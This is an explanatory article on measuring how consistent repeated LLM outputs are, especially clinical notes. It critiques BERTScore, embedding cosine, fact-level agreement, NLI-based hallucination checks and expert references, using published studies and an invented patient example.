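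Models had to write very long texts, such as a novel about someone called Jeff. One test required 100 sections and, judging by the published scores, about 20,000 words. All the models below date from 2024, so their output lengths are a poor guide to how much current models can write.

| Model | Mean length in words | Standard deviation | Variation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 2,866 | 45.4% |
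| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 326 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 41 | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 3 | 1.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most stable length because it stopped after two of the 100 sections every time. He et al. call such consistent failure to finish "pseudo-stability". Variation in length usually indicated a problem too. When they read the outputs of the least stable models, they mostly found texts that ended early or got stuck in loops, and few that told the story differently.

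The paper also proposes a remedy. Once a section reaches its target length, the method raises the model's score for the next section's heading, and it blocks the token that ends the text until the last section. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words on average, with a coefficient of variation of 14.0%. The paper reports a 69% reduction in volatility relative to LongWriter-8B. Qwen2.5-7B's own coefficient was 17.0% without the method, so its relative variation fell only slightly. The main gain was in its average length, which rose about 35-fold.

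Word counts are worth reporting for any test of long texts, but they can only suggest that the content differs. Texts with the same word count can still disagree, as "every four hours" and "every six hours" do.

### Matching tokens with BERTScore

Older measures count the words and phrases that two texts share. BLEU, developed for machine translation, is the best known. These measures can score a paraphrase below a sentence with a different meaning. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares two words with the reference and the second only one.

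BERTScore compares embeddings instead. An encoder, a network such as BERT that turns text into embeddings, produces one for every token. Each embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound get different embeddings. BERTScore then calculates the cosine between the embedding of every token in one text and that of every token in the other. It matches each token with its closest counterpart, and the score is based on the average cosine of these matches.

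Take "denies vomiting" as the reference and "reports no vomiting" as the candidate, the text under test. Suppose each word is one token and the cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | reports | no | vomiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **denies** | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **vomiting** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The two embeddings of "vomiting" differ a little because the words before them differ. Recall is the average best match for the tokens of the reference. "Denies" goes with "no" and "vomiting" with "vomiting", so recall is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2, or 0.875. Precision is the average best match for the tokens of the candidate, which is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3, or 0.783. In symbols, with reference *x* and candidate *y*:

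$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y}\cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x}\cos(x_i, y_j)$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall and comes to 0.83 here. Omissions in the candidate tend to lower recall, and additions tend to lower precision. When a tester compares two runs, neither is the reference. Swapping them swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 is the natural choice for a stability test. Ten runs give 45 pairwise F1 scores, and the tester takes their mean or median.

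Zhang and colleagues call the matching "greedy" because each token takes its best match even if another token has already taken the same one, so repeating a sentence lowers a note's score only a little. A token can also match any token in the other text, so a longer text gives it more chances of a close match. This is harmless in a sentence, but in a full clinical note the "four" in "every four hours" might match the "four" in "four days ago".

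An optional weighting makes rare tokens count more than common ones like "the", which might help with drug names and doses. But the developers no longer turn it on by default because the improvement was inconsistent, and they warn that the weights become unreliable when there are few reference texts.

### One embedding for the whole text

The other common score is the mean cosine similarity between pairs of runs, with each text represented by a single embedding. An encoder built for this purpose typically produces that embedding by averaging the token embeddings. This score takes much less computation than BERTScore. Comparing ten notes takes ten embeddings and 45 cosines, while BERTScore needs 90,000 cosines to compare two notes of 300 tokens.

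Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, used such a score to test how consistently a model extracts information from a document. They gave DeepSeek-V3 a published paper that simulates the behaviour of shop staff, along with 44 questions about the data behind it. The prompt limited each answer to 100 words. They ran it eight times, each time in a new chat, which gave 28 pairs of answers to each question. The mean cosine was 0.664, but it varied a lot with the type of question:

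| Type of question | Mean cosine across runs |
|---|---|
| Factual (one question) | 0.921 |
| Descriptive, such as which data the model used | 0.750 |
| Evaluative, such as how good the reporting is | 0.586 |
| Explanatory, such as why the researchers chose those data | 0.551 |

The high factual score is weak evidence about factual questions in general because it comes from a single question, which asked for the paper's publication details and left little room for different wording. The gap between descriptive and explanatory questions is more informative because there were 23 and 13 of them, respectively. Siebers and Frantz attribute the gap to the reasoning that explanations require. But explanations can also be worded in more ways, and cosine similarity doesn't distinguish a different reason from a different phrasing of the same reason.

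In Siebers and Frantz's comparison with a human's answers, for example, one question was why the researchers had not used certain data. The human and DeepSeek both answered that the question didn't apply, but the human explained that data "was used when it existed", while DeepSeek referred to the answer to the previous question. Siebers and Frantz judge the content to be the same and attribute the low similarity to the wording. They treat the cosine only as a rough measure of whether two texts cover the same topic.

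### What counts as a high score?

DeepSeek's 0.664 can't be compared with the results for the clinical notes of Carandang and colleagues, where every model's median BERTScore between runs was above 0.96. This is mainly because BERTScores are rarely low, whatever texts are being compared.

In theory, BERTScore can range from −1 to 1. In practice, even unrelated sentences score high with some encoders. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They put together a million pairs of random sentences from the web, take the average score of these pairs, *b*, as a baseline, and stretch the scale so that the baseline becomes 0:

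$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

In an example on the software's download page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, the same texts score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for roberta-large, the usual English encoder. Rescaling makes differences easier to see without changing which text ranks higher.

A baseline of random web sentences is still too easy to beat for most purposes. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) made a harder one in *RECOM*. They had five small models answer 11,528 Reddit questions in under 50 words and compared the answers with people's replies. Then they shuffled the answers so that each question was paired with another question's answer. The real answers had a raw BERTScore of 85.3% to 86.6%, only one to three points above the shuffled ones. The shuffled answers therefore scored well above the 0.664 that DeepSeek got for repeated answers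 to the same question.

A stability test can use the same method by comparing a note on Russell with notes on other patients that the same model wrote from the same prompt. Notes on different patients will share headings and stock phrases, so their similarity might be 0.90. A score of 0.96 between notes on Russell is then much weaker evidence of stability than it seemed. As with Krippendorff's alpha, this baseline depends on the mix of patients, so it is better to report both numbers than to combine them.

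Krishnappa and colleagues also found that cosines of whole-text embeddings separated real answers from shuffled ones better than BERTScore did. The gap between the averages was about two standard deviations for cosine and 0.8 for BERTScore precision. But cosine hardly distinguished the five models. BERTScore precision seemed to, with gaps of up to 0.63 standard deviations, but the largest gap fell to 0.09 when the team controlled for answer length. The models may have been about equally good, since three AI judges also found only small differences between them. In stability tests, a difference in BERTScore may therefore be mostly a difference in length, which is another reason to report word counts.

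Scores, and therefore any pass mark, also depend on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve, and the developers ask researchers to publish a code that records which encoder and layer they used. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) counts an answer as correct if its BERTScore is at least 0.8, because that cut-off agreed best with human raters. But the download page's example implies a baseline of 0.83, so with that encoder an average pair of unrelated sentences would pass.

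Siebers and Frantz don't name their encoder, so their cosine similarity of 0.664 is hard to compare even with other cosine scores. They call scores of 0.8 or above close equivalence and scores below 0.6 dispersion, but those ranges have no general meaning. On the rescaled measure that Shyr and colleagues use for medical diagnoses, 0.664 would be 0.83. The differences between question types in Siebers and Frantz's study are safer to interpret, because the model and scoring method stayed the same.

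### Wrong numbers and missing negations

Changing a number can greatly alter a sentence's meaning while leaving almost all of its words in place. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how BERTScore responds to such changes in financial texts. "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%" scored 0.9764. "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and "Revenue increased by 4%" scored lower, at 0.9639, although the numbers are much closer.

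Huang and colleagues blame the way encoders split text. The encoder breaks "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so it has no single embedding for the quantity. The numbers "4" and "40" are one token each, and their embeddings match closely.

The researchers then changed the numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media. When the changes were random, BERTScore ranked the version with the closest number above the version with the most distant one 92% of the time. With more specific changes, such as moving a date or adding a zero, this fell to 83%. An encoder with extra training on financial documents did about as well. BERTScore therefore responds to numbers, but often only slightly.

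In a harder test, they took two different sentences, changed a number in each, and checked whether the smaller change got the higher score. BERTScore was right 48% of the time on the specific changes, which is about chance. This counts less against BERTScore than it seems to, because they ranked changes by absolute size. A change from $1,000,000 to $1,000,100 counts as bigger than a change from $1 to $50, and it isn't obvious that a good measure should rank them that way.

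All of these were short texts, and the problem gets worse with length. Suppose two notes of 300 tokens are identical except that one has oxycodone every "four" hours and the other every "six". If the cosine between those two tokens is 0.90 and the rest match perfectly, F1 is 1 − 0.10/300, or 0.9997. Replacing "denies" with "no" would lower F1 by twice as much with the invented cosine of 0.80, although it changes nothing for the patient. Even if "four" and "six" had a cosine of 0, F1 would only fall to 0.997. In a real encoder, the changed word would also slightly shift the embeddings of nearby words, but most of the note would be unaffected.

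Negations have the same problem, since deleting "no" from "no masses" removes only one token from a 300-token note but reverses the finding. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a paper on reconstructing speech from brain recordings, warns that embedding scores can penalise reversed negations and missing content too lightly. In its experiments, fixed sentences that did not depend on the recordings got fairly high BERTScores, even though almost every word was wrong. Two notes can therefore get a high similarity score even if they seriously contradict each other.

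### Texts that are too long for the encoder

Some encoders never process the end of a long text. According to PyPI, the usual English encoder for BERTScore accepts 510 tokens plus two markers, and the software cuts off the rest. At about three quarters of a word per token, 510 tokens is roughly 380 words. The limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular encoder for whole texts, is 256 tokens, or about 190 words.

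Overriding the lower limit is possible but doesn't help. Tom Aarsen, of the organisation behind the Sentence Transformers software, explained in a reply to *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512* that the encoder was trained on texts shorter than 256 tokens, and that in tests it did worse with 512 tokens of a text than with only the first 256.

Cutting off the end can make outputs look more stable than they are. Suppose ten notes on Russell each have 700 tokens and the prescription comes in the last paragraph. If the first 510 tokens are identical, BERTScore is 1, even if every note gives a different dose. Runs at temperature 0 are also most alike at the beginning. The texts about Richard Feynman first differed after 102 tokens, so an encoder with a limit of 100 tokens would have cut off every difference. BERTScore would cover about the first 6% of an average LongWriter-8B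 text, which has 6,320 words.

An encoder that accepts longer texts can get around the limit. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, uses ModernBERT, which takes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. It divides longer texts into windows that overlap by 1,024 tokens. Each token in an overlap gets its embedding from only one window, so no token counts twice. The software then matches tokens across both full texts. This covers every word, but a wrong dose affects the score less among thousands of tokens than among hundreds, and the new encoder needs its own baseline.

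Clinical notes have headings, so a tester can also score them one section at a time. Each section will usually fit within the limit, and each word affects the score more. At the earlier cosine of 0.90, changing "six" to "four" in a 20-token medication list would lower F1 by 0.005, compared with 0.0003 in the full note. Swapping "denies" for "no" in a symptom list of the same length would still lower F1 more, by 0.01.

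## How can repeated texts be compared fact by fact?

Comparing notes fact by fact makes a wrong dose easier to spot when hundreds of other words match. A tester breaks each note into single statements and checks whether the notes from the other runs contain them. Fact-level agreement is the share of these statements, or of the items on a checklist, that the runs treat the same way.

### Splitting, matching and labelling

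The tester first splits each note into statements that make sense on their own. For example, "CT showed a half-centimetre stone, so I prescribed oxycodone every six to eight hours" contains three: the scan showed a stone of that size, the doctor prescribed oxycodone, and Russell should take the oxycodone every six to eight hours. The tester then aligns the statements across runs by pairing those on the same point, even if their wording and position differ. The tester labels each pair as agreeing or contradictory, and labels a statement as missing from a run that has nothing on that point. Finally, the tester summarises the labels in one or two numbers.

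An expert can also list the facts in advance, so that the tester only has to align each run with the list. Suppose the list for Russell has ten facts. The first eight are where the pain is, that it comes and goes, that it travels towards the groin, that Tylenol hasn't helped, that he hasn't vomited, the size of the stone, the oxycodone and the interval between doses. Fact 9 is that his father had kidney stones, and fact 10 is that he should come back in one to two weeks. Three runs give this result:

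| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts 1 to 8 | present | present | present |
| Fact 9 (father's kidney stones) | present | missing | missing |
| Fact 10 (return visit) | missing | present | missing |

Eight of the ten facts appear in all runs. To compare two runs, the tester can divide the number of facts in both by the number in either, a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

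A and B share eight facts and have ten distinct facts between them, so their overlap is 0.80. C also shares eight facts with A and eight with B, but each of those pairs has only nine distinct facts, so both overlaps are 0.89.

This measure excludes facts that both runs omit, while fact-level agreement counts them as matches. The difference is small here but can be large when a model covers little of a long list. For example, if two runs share two of 20 items and each includes one more that the other lacks, their overlap is 0.50 but their fact-level agreement is 90%.

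With an expert's list, a tester can find facts that every run left out. A list built from the runs themselves would not include those facts. But an expert's list won't include statements that a model invents, so the tester still has to split the notes to find them.

### Omissions, contradictions and consequences

Suppose Run C also lists the oxycodone as every four hours. If the tester marks fact 8 as present whenever a note gives an interval, the table stays the same. If the tester counts the wrong interval as a separate fact, A and C share seven facts out of ten, and their overlap falls from 0.89 to 0.70. If Run C had left out the interval, the overlap would have been 0.78.

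The overlap therefore penalises a contradiction only slightly more than an omission. The difference is larger for a doctor, who can easily notice a missing interval but may not notice a wrong one, so it is better to count contradictions separately. Some omissions are just as misleading, though. If the only drug under "Current medications" is Tylenol, a reader will conclude that Russell isn't taking oxycodone.

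Each fact can be given a weight that reflects how much it matters. With the wrong interval in Run C, Runs A and C treat eight of the ten facts in the same way, so their agreement is 80%. If the interval has a weight of 5 and every other fact a weight of 1, agreement drops to 8/14, or 57%. If the runs had instead contradicted each other on whether the pain comes and goes, the unweighted agreement would still be 80%, but the weighted agreement would be 86%. Because the weights are a matter of judgement, experts should set them before seeing the outputs.

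Another option is to report the lowest score for any single fact instead of the average. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tried both when using agreement between runs to predict a long answer's accuracy. The lowest score predicted overall accuracy less well than the average, with correlations 0.10 to 0.17 lower. They still suggest that the lowest score may be the better choice in high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the average.

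### The same total from different facts

The number of facts covered can stay almost constant while the facts themselves change. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, found this with the records of patients awaiting a knee replacement. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 to list the cost-related points a doctor should raise with each patient, such as extra tests or help at home. Surgeons, a nurse and a health economist had already agreed on the necessary points for each patient. The researchers ran the prompt three times for 24 of the 80 patients. Two researchers matched the model's points to the experts' by meaning, and their judgements agreed 97.3% of the time.

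The three runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of the 180 necessary points. These totals suggest almost perfect stability, but the points behind them varied:

| Number of runs covering the point | Points |
|---|---|
| Three | 126 |
| Two | 27 |
| One | 18 |
| None | 9 |

The model therefore covered 45 points, a quarter of the total, in some runs but not in others. Ma and colleagues count 54 points as not consistently covered, but their count includes the nine that the model left out every time, which are failures of coverage rather than stability.

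The overlap between pairs of runs was 0.81 to 0.82, but it would have been about 0.71 even if the model had picked 83% of the points at random in each run. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, and it works for a checklist though not for whole notes. On average, two runs disagreed on 16.7% of the points, while randomly shuffled labels would disagree on 27.8%, so alpha is only about 0.40.

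The model was more consistent when it only had to identify risk factors. In a separate task, it marked 17 risk factors, such as hypertension, as present or absent in the same 24 records, and 5.9% of the labels changed across runs. Much of the instability therefore seems to have come from turning a patient's condition into points for discussion.

The researchers also looked for unsafe statements, such as an assurance that extra costs were unlikely for a patient with a severe knee deformity. Each run had such statements for three or four patients. For three patients, they appeared in only some runs, so one safe list is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

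ChatGPT's web interface doesn't show the temperature or the exact version of the model. The first runs were done some days before the others, so an update in between could have changed the output. But the second and third runs had no more in common with each other than with the first, so an update probably explains little of the variation. The 24 patients were not a random sample, so the percentages might differ for other patients.

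### Similar programmes, different intensities

Facts can also vary between runs when a whole-text similarity score is high. Lee (2026), in *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write exercise programmes for six fictional people, 20 times each at a temperature of 1.0. The mean cosine similarity between runs was 0.879 to 0.939, depending on the person. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified the resistance training in the first four weeks as low, moderate or high intensity, based on the weight as a percentage of the most the person can lift once. A programme was unclassifiable if its text didn't give this percentage or enough information to estimate it.

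The last column below is the share of the 190 pairs of runs that fell into the same class, calculated from Lee's counts:

| Person | Mean cosine | Resistance intensity in 20 runs | Pairs in the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from colon cancer surgery | 0.939 | 15 low, 1 moderate, 4 unclassifiable | 58% |
| Knee arthritis and a risk of falls | 0.933 | 17 low, 3 unclassifiable | 73% |
| High blood pressure, diabetes and obesity | 0.895 | 15 low, 5 unclassifiable | 61% |
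| Healthy, wants to lose fat | 0.891 | 19 moderate, 1 high | 90% |
| Diabetes and obesity | 0.887 | 15 low, 3 moderate, 2 unclassifiable | 57% |
| Healthy, wants to build muscle | 0.879 | 14 moderate, 6 high | 56% |

Cosine similarity was a poor measure of whether exercise intensity stayed the same. The programmes for the cancer patient had the highest cosine similarity, but two picked at random had only a 58% chance of being in the same intensity class. The programmes for fat loss had lower cosine similarity, but their intensity varied much less. Lee warns that cosine similarity may not capture a change from 50% to 70% of maximum heart rate. The scores may also cover only the first 256 tokens of each programme, because the encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

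For the four patients with medical conditions, 10% to 25% of the programmes were unclassifiable because they omitted the percentage the prompt asked for. The shifts from low to moderate and from moderate to high are closer to contradictions, because two runs prescribed different levels of effort for the same person.

Some of Lee's other results also look less stable on inspection. Lee describes the frequency of exercise as consistent, but the most common weekly pattern for each of the four patients appeared in only 45% to 50% of runs. All 120 programmes contained all four kinds of safety advice that Lee looked for, such as warnings and symptoms to monitor, but the warnings themselves may have differed.

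Sorting numbers into classes can hide large differences and exaggerate small ones. Lifting 50% and 69% of the maximum both count as moderate, while 49% and 50% fall into different classes. Lee also didn't check Claude's classifications against experts', so some of the variation may come from Claude and not from the programmes. Classifying each programme twice would have given an idea of how much.

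### Does one statement imply another?

Software that compares free text needs a rule for when two statements agree. The usual rule comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text bears on the truth of another. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and contradicts it if the two can't both be true. Otherwise, the relation is neutral.

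Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Russell takes oxycodone every six to eight hours" entails "Russell takes oxycodone", but the second statement doesn't entail the first because it leaves the interval open. Two statements that entail each other have the same meaning, while one-way entailment shows that one of them has more detail. A neutral result usually indicates an omission. For example, a run that doesn't mention Russell's father is neutral towards the statement that his father had kidney stones.

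Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this idea in *SelfCheckGPT* to find statements that a model had invented. They assumed that facts a model has learned recur when it answers again, while inventions tend to vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and 20 more versions of each, then used several methods to compare every sentence in the original passages with the new versions. Scores from an NLI model correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of the passages' accuracy. Asking a language model whether each new version supported the sentence did slightly better, at 0.78, while BERTScore reached 0.58.

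Their NLI score isn't suitable for finding omissions. It divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and entailment, ignoring the neutral class, so the score for an omission depends mostly on noise. Suppose the model compares the statement about Russell's father with a run that doesn't mention him, and the result is 97% neutral, 2% entailment and 1% contradiction. The score is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If the entailment and contradiction probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.67.

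### Why whole notes do not form groups

The next step was to group answers by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all answers have the same meaning and rises as the answers spread over more groups. The simplest version uses only the number of answers in each group:

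$$H = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Here *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of answers in group *k*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of how often Russell should take oxycodone. If eight answers mean every six to eight hours and two mean every four hours, the entropy is 0.72. If all ten had different meanings, it would be 3.32.

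This works for short answers but not for whole notes. In the original table, Run A contains everything in Run C plus the father's kidney stones, so A entails C but not the reverse. A and B each have a fact that the other lacks, so neither entails the other. All three notes therefore end up in separate groups. They share eight facts and don't contradict each other, but their entropy is at its maximum, the same as for notes about three different patients.

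The problem appears even when answers are much shorter than a note. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a set of questions and the number of groups. Across five such sets, the model's answers averaged only about four words. Once every answer is in its own group, the entropy is the same whether the answers are nearly identical or completely different.

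### Methods for long texts

Farquhar and colleagues adapted their method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They used questions because generating each sentence again didn't work, since one version might be about the person's family and the next about their profession.

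This can help find invented facts, but it replaces the original prompt with many short ones. A model might give the right interval every time someone asks how often Russell should take oxycodone and still leave it out of half its notes, so a stability test has to compare the notes themselves.

*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does compare the original runs. It reports that earlier methods, when comparing long answers as wholes, rated all pairs as very similar, the opposite of what happens with groups. Its own method takes each sentence in one run and checks whether each of the other runs supports it. Every run takes a turn as the source of the sentences because support can differ by direction. Run A supports all eight facts in Run C, but Run C supports only eight of the nine in Run A.

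A sentence can still mix facts that recur with facts that don't. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes the usual practice as splitting long answers into sentences that each convey a distinct claim. But answers in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments had about five times as many claims as sentences. A version of LUQ that splits answers into single facts did better than the original.

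Bouchard and colleagues compared the main methods on biographies and short texts about science and geography, with ten extra runs per prompt. One simple method takes each claim from one run and averages the probability that the other runs entail it. This method was the best or within 0.01 of the best for all five models on both sets of questions. It worked better than the LUQ formula, which, like SelfCheckGPT, leaves out the neutral class. Most of the benefit came from the first five extra runs.

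The simple method also requires fewer comparisons. With about 25 claims per run and ten other runs, it takes 250, while comparing every claim with every claim in the other runs takes 6,250. It also avoids having to align the runs, which *DECK* (2026) lists as an open problem when runs reword or reorder their content. But it gives only a degree of support for each claim. Finding the statement in another run that conflicts with a claim still requires aligning the two runs.

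All these results are indirect evidence about stability tests, because the researchers judged each method by how well it found false claims, not by how accurately it measured agreement.

### Errors in splitting

A language model usually splits the text into facts. *IUQ* (2026) prompts the model for "the smallest possible standalone and self-contained facts". These requirements can conflict, because the smallest piece of a sentence often doesn't make sense alone. For example, "every six to eight hours" is useless without the name of the drug.

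Very small claims also cause trouble for methods that turn claims into questions, because one question can have several correct answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is what her profession was, but she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could give a different correct answer each time. Using the full sentence with all five professions avoids this, because only the whole list answers the question completely.

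The size of the statements also changes the score. If the splitter keeps "oxycodone every six to eight hours for pain" as one statement, a wrong interval makes the whole statement disagree. If it separates the drug, the interval and the reason into three statements, two of them still agree. Splitting two matching notes differently can also create a disagreement between them. A tester can estimate this error by splitting the same note twice and comparing the results, since any difference must come from the splitter.

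### Errors in judging

When used to compare statements, NLI models tend to produce false disagreements, while embeddings tend to produce false agreement. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common methods on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. When two correct answers differed a lot in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France, NLI models gave them an average score of only 0.29. When the researchers changed the key fact in a correct answer, the embeddings of the original and changed answers still had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

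Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that also takes the question into account, and it improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. This is promising for short answers, but it is less clear how to use the encoder for a clinical note, which isn't written to answer one specific question.

Sometimes there is no single right judgement about whether two answers agree. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave a launch date of 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put them in separate groups, although the difference probably didn't matter in that context. *Calibrated?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5-mini grouped medical answers by clinical meaning, under instructions to match those recommending the same drug or drug class. Under that rule, oxycodone and morphine could count as agreement, which might be acceptable in a general discussion of pain relief but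 not in a prescription. The tester has to decide how much detail matters before starting the comparison.

Even a small error rate matters when contradictions are rare. Suppose 1,000 pairs of statements include ten real contradictions. A judging model that finds all ten but also flags 3% of the other pairs will flag about 40 pairs, and three quarters of them will be false alarms. A clinician can read the 40 and discard the false alarms. But a real judging model will also miss some contradictions, and someone has to read a sample of the pairs it labelled as agreeing to estimate how many.

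## What do expert references and human judges add?

A tester who has found every contradiction between ten notes still needs the transcript, an expert's note or an expert's opinion to decide which notes are right. Comparing runs with each other measures stability. Comparing a run with the source material measures faithfulness, which means that the source supports everything in the note. Comparing a run with an expert's text measures correctness by that expert's standard.

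The results can differ for the same detail. Suppose the expert's note on Russell has the right interval for the oxycodone, but also the "no masses" that the doctor in the transcript never mentions. All ten runs agree in each of these cases:

| In all ten notes | Do the runs agree? | Does the transcript support it? | Does it match the expert's note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone every four hours | Yes | No | No |
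| "No masses" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing about masses | Yes | Yes | No |

In the test by Carandang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's notes typically had a BERTScore of 97.4 with each other and 87.3 with the expert's note. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the scores were 100 and 85.6. A model's runs share writing habits that the expert doesn't, so these gaps don't mean that a tenth of each note is wrong. The data include only one expert's note per patient, so we can't tell how close a second expert's note would have been to the first.

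### One expert's note as the standard

The distance between a text and a single reference reflects errors, but also differences in style and in what each writer chose to record. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) shows how large those differences can be. For each of 57 mock consultations, five general practitioners listened to the recording, took rough notes, and then corrected five finished notes until they were accurate and relevant. Software had written four of the finished notes and the consulting doctor had written the fifth, but the reviewers didn't know that any note was human.

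The reviewers found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each doctor's note. The software averaged 3.9 and 6.6, but its models were far weaker than today's. A senior clinician then checked two of the doctors' notes. In one, the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when the patient had said that only one child was. The senior clinician found nothing wrong in the other note, where the reviewers had marked as errors some conditions that the doctor had inferred and the patient hadn't stated.

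The reviewers also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements in a note and 0.37 for the number of omissions. Moramarco and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes in a difficult task and partly to style, since some doctors record everything and others only the most important facts. Experts might therefore disagree about whether a note that leaves out the kidney stones of Russell's father is incomplete.

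### Edit distance against BERTScore

The same study tested 18 automatic metrics against the reviewers' work. One was Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. These are the rank correlations with the time reviewers spent correcting a note:

| Reference text | Edit distance | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's original note | 0.55 | 0.50 |
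| The reviewer's rough notes | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| The reviewer's corrected version of the same note | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between these two metrics. The corrected version gave the highest correlations because the reviewers made it by editing the note being tested. A tester rarely has such a reference for a new output.

A note's sentence count alone had a correlation of 0.41 with correction time. When the doctor's note was the reference, only edit distance, BERTScore and METEOR, a word-matching measure, correlated more strongly, and METEOR only barely. When the rough notes were the reference, only edit distance did.

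Edit distance has less of an advantage in predicting errors. When Moramarco and colleagues averaged each metric over the three references, BERTScore correlated at 0.71 with the total number of errors and edit distance at 0.65. Using the best match among the references instead raised the correlations to 0.74 for BERTScore and 0.76 for edit distance.

Edit distance probably does well on correction time because it roughly measures how much the reviewers typed. It also covers the whole text, however long. But changing a dose from "four" to "six" takes four edits, while changing "denies" to "no" takes five, so the harmless change counts for more than the wrong dose. Moving a paragraph also takes many edits, even if every fact stays the same. In a stability test, edit distance can estimate the work of turning one run into another, but not whether the difference would harm a patient.

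### Adding references

With several reference texts, a tester can score each output against the closest one, so that a model isn't penalised for agreeing with one expert rather than another. *WHBench* (2026), a set of questions on women's health, has independent answers from four to six experts per question. These answers averaged 94 words, while typical model outputs have 200 to 500. Comparing a model with all of these experts would allow for their differences but still penalise it for length, because they all wrote briefly.

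Better conditions can also produce better references. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of online consultations, had physicians answer 200 cases with ample time and unrestricted access to reference materials. Judged by the same criteria, their answers were clearly better than the replies doctors had originally given online.

A model can also do better than the reference. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test covered conversations, not clinical notes. But where a model's answers are better than a physician's, their distance from the physician's text is a poor measure of error.

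One remedy is to score the reference too. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, specialists wrote "Gold notes" from the same audio and transcript the software had. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing whether a specialist or the software had written each one.

### Error counts and the PDQI-9

A checklist keeps differences in wording out of the comparison, because the expert specifies only the content. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had clinical experts list the elements each note should contain. Two raters then counted omissions, incorrect facts and additions (information that wasn't in the transcript). For example, one note called a patient's weight loss intentional when nobody had said whether it was. Moramarco and colleagues also had their reviewers mark an error as critical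 if it could lead to legal liability, which lets a tester count serious errors separately.

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) measures the quality of the note as a whole. A rater scores the note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, for a total of 9 to 45: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. According to Kernberg and colleagues, earlier research linked a score of 26.2 to notes rated "terrible or bad" and 36.6 to notes rated "good or excellent".

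Accuracy is only one of the nine items. If a note on Russell gives the wrong interval for the oxycodone, and a rater scores it 1 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other items, its total is 41, well within the good range. A stability test should therefore report the items separately.

Raters have trouble with some items. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* left out "useful" because its definition was too ambiguous to apply, and "up to date" because the raters didn't have the patient's other recent notes. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* left out one item and reworded another. Totals from modified versions aren't comparable with the usual benchmarks. The scale may also suit some settings better than others. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study in emergency medicine in which the scale didn't adequately distinguish good notes from bad ones.

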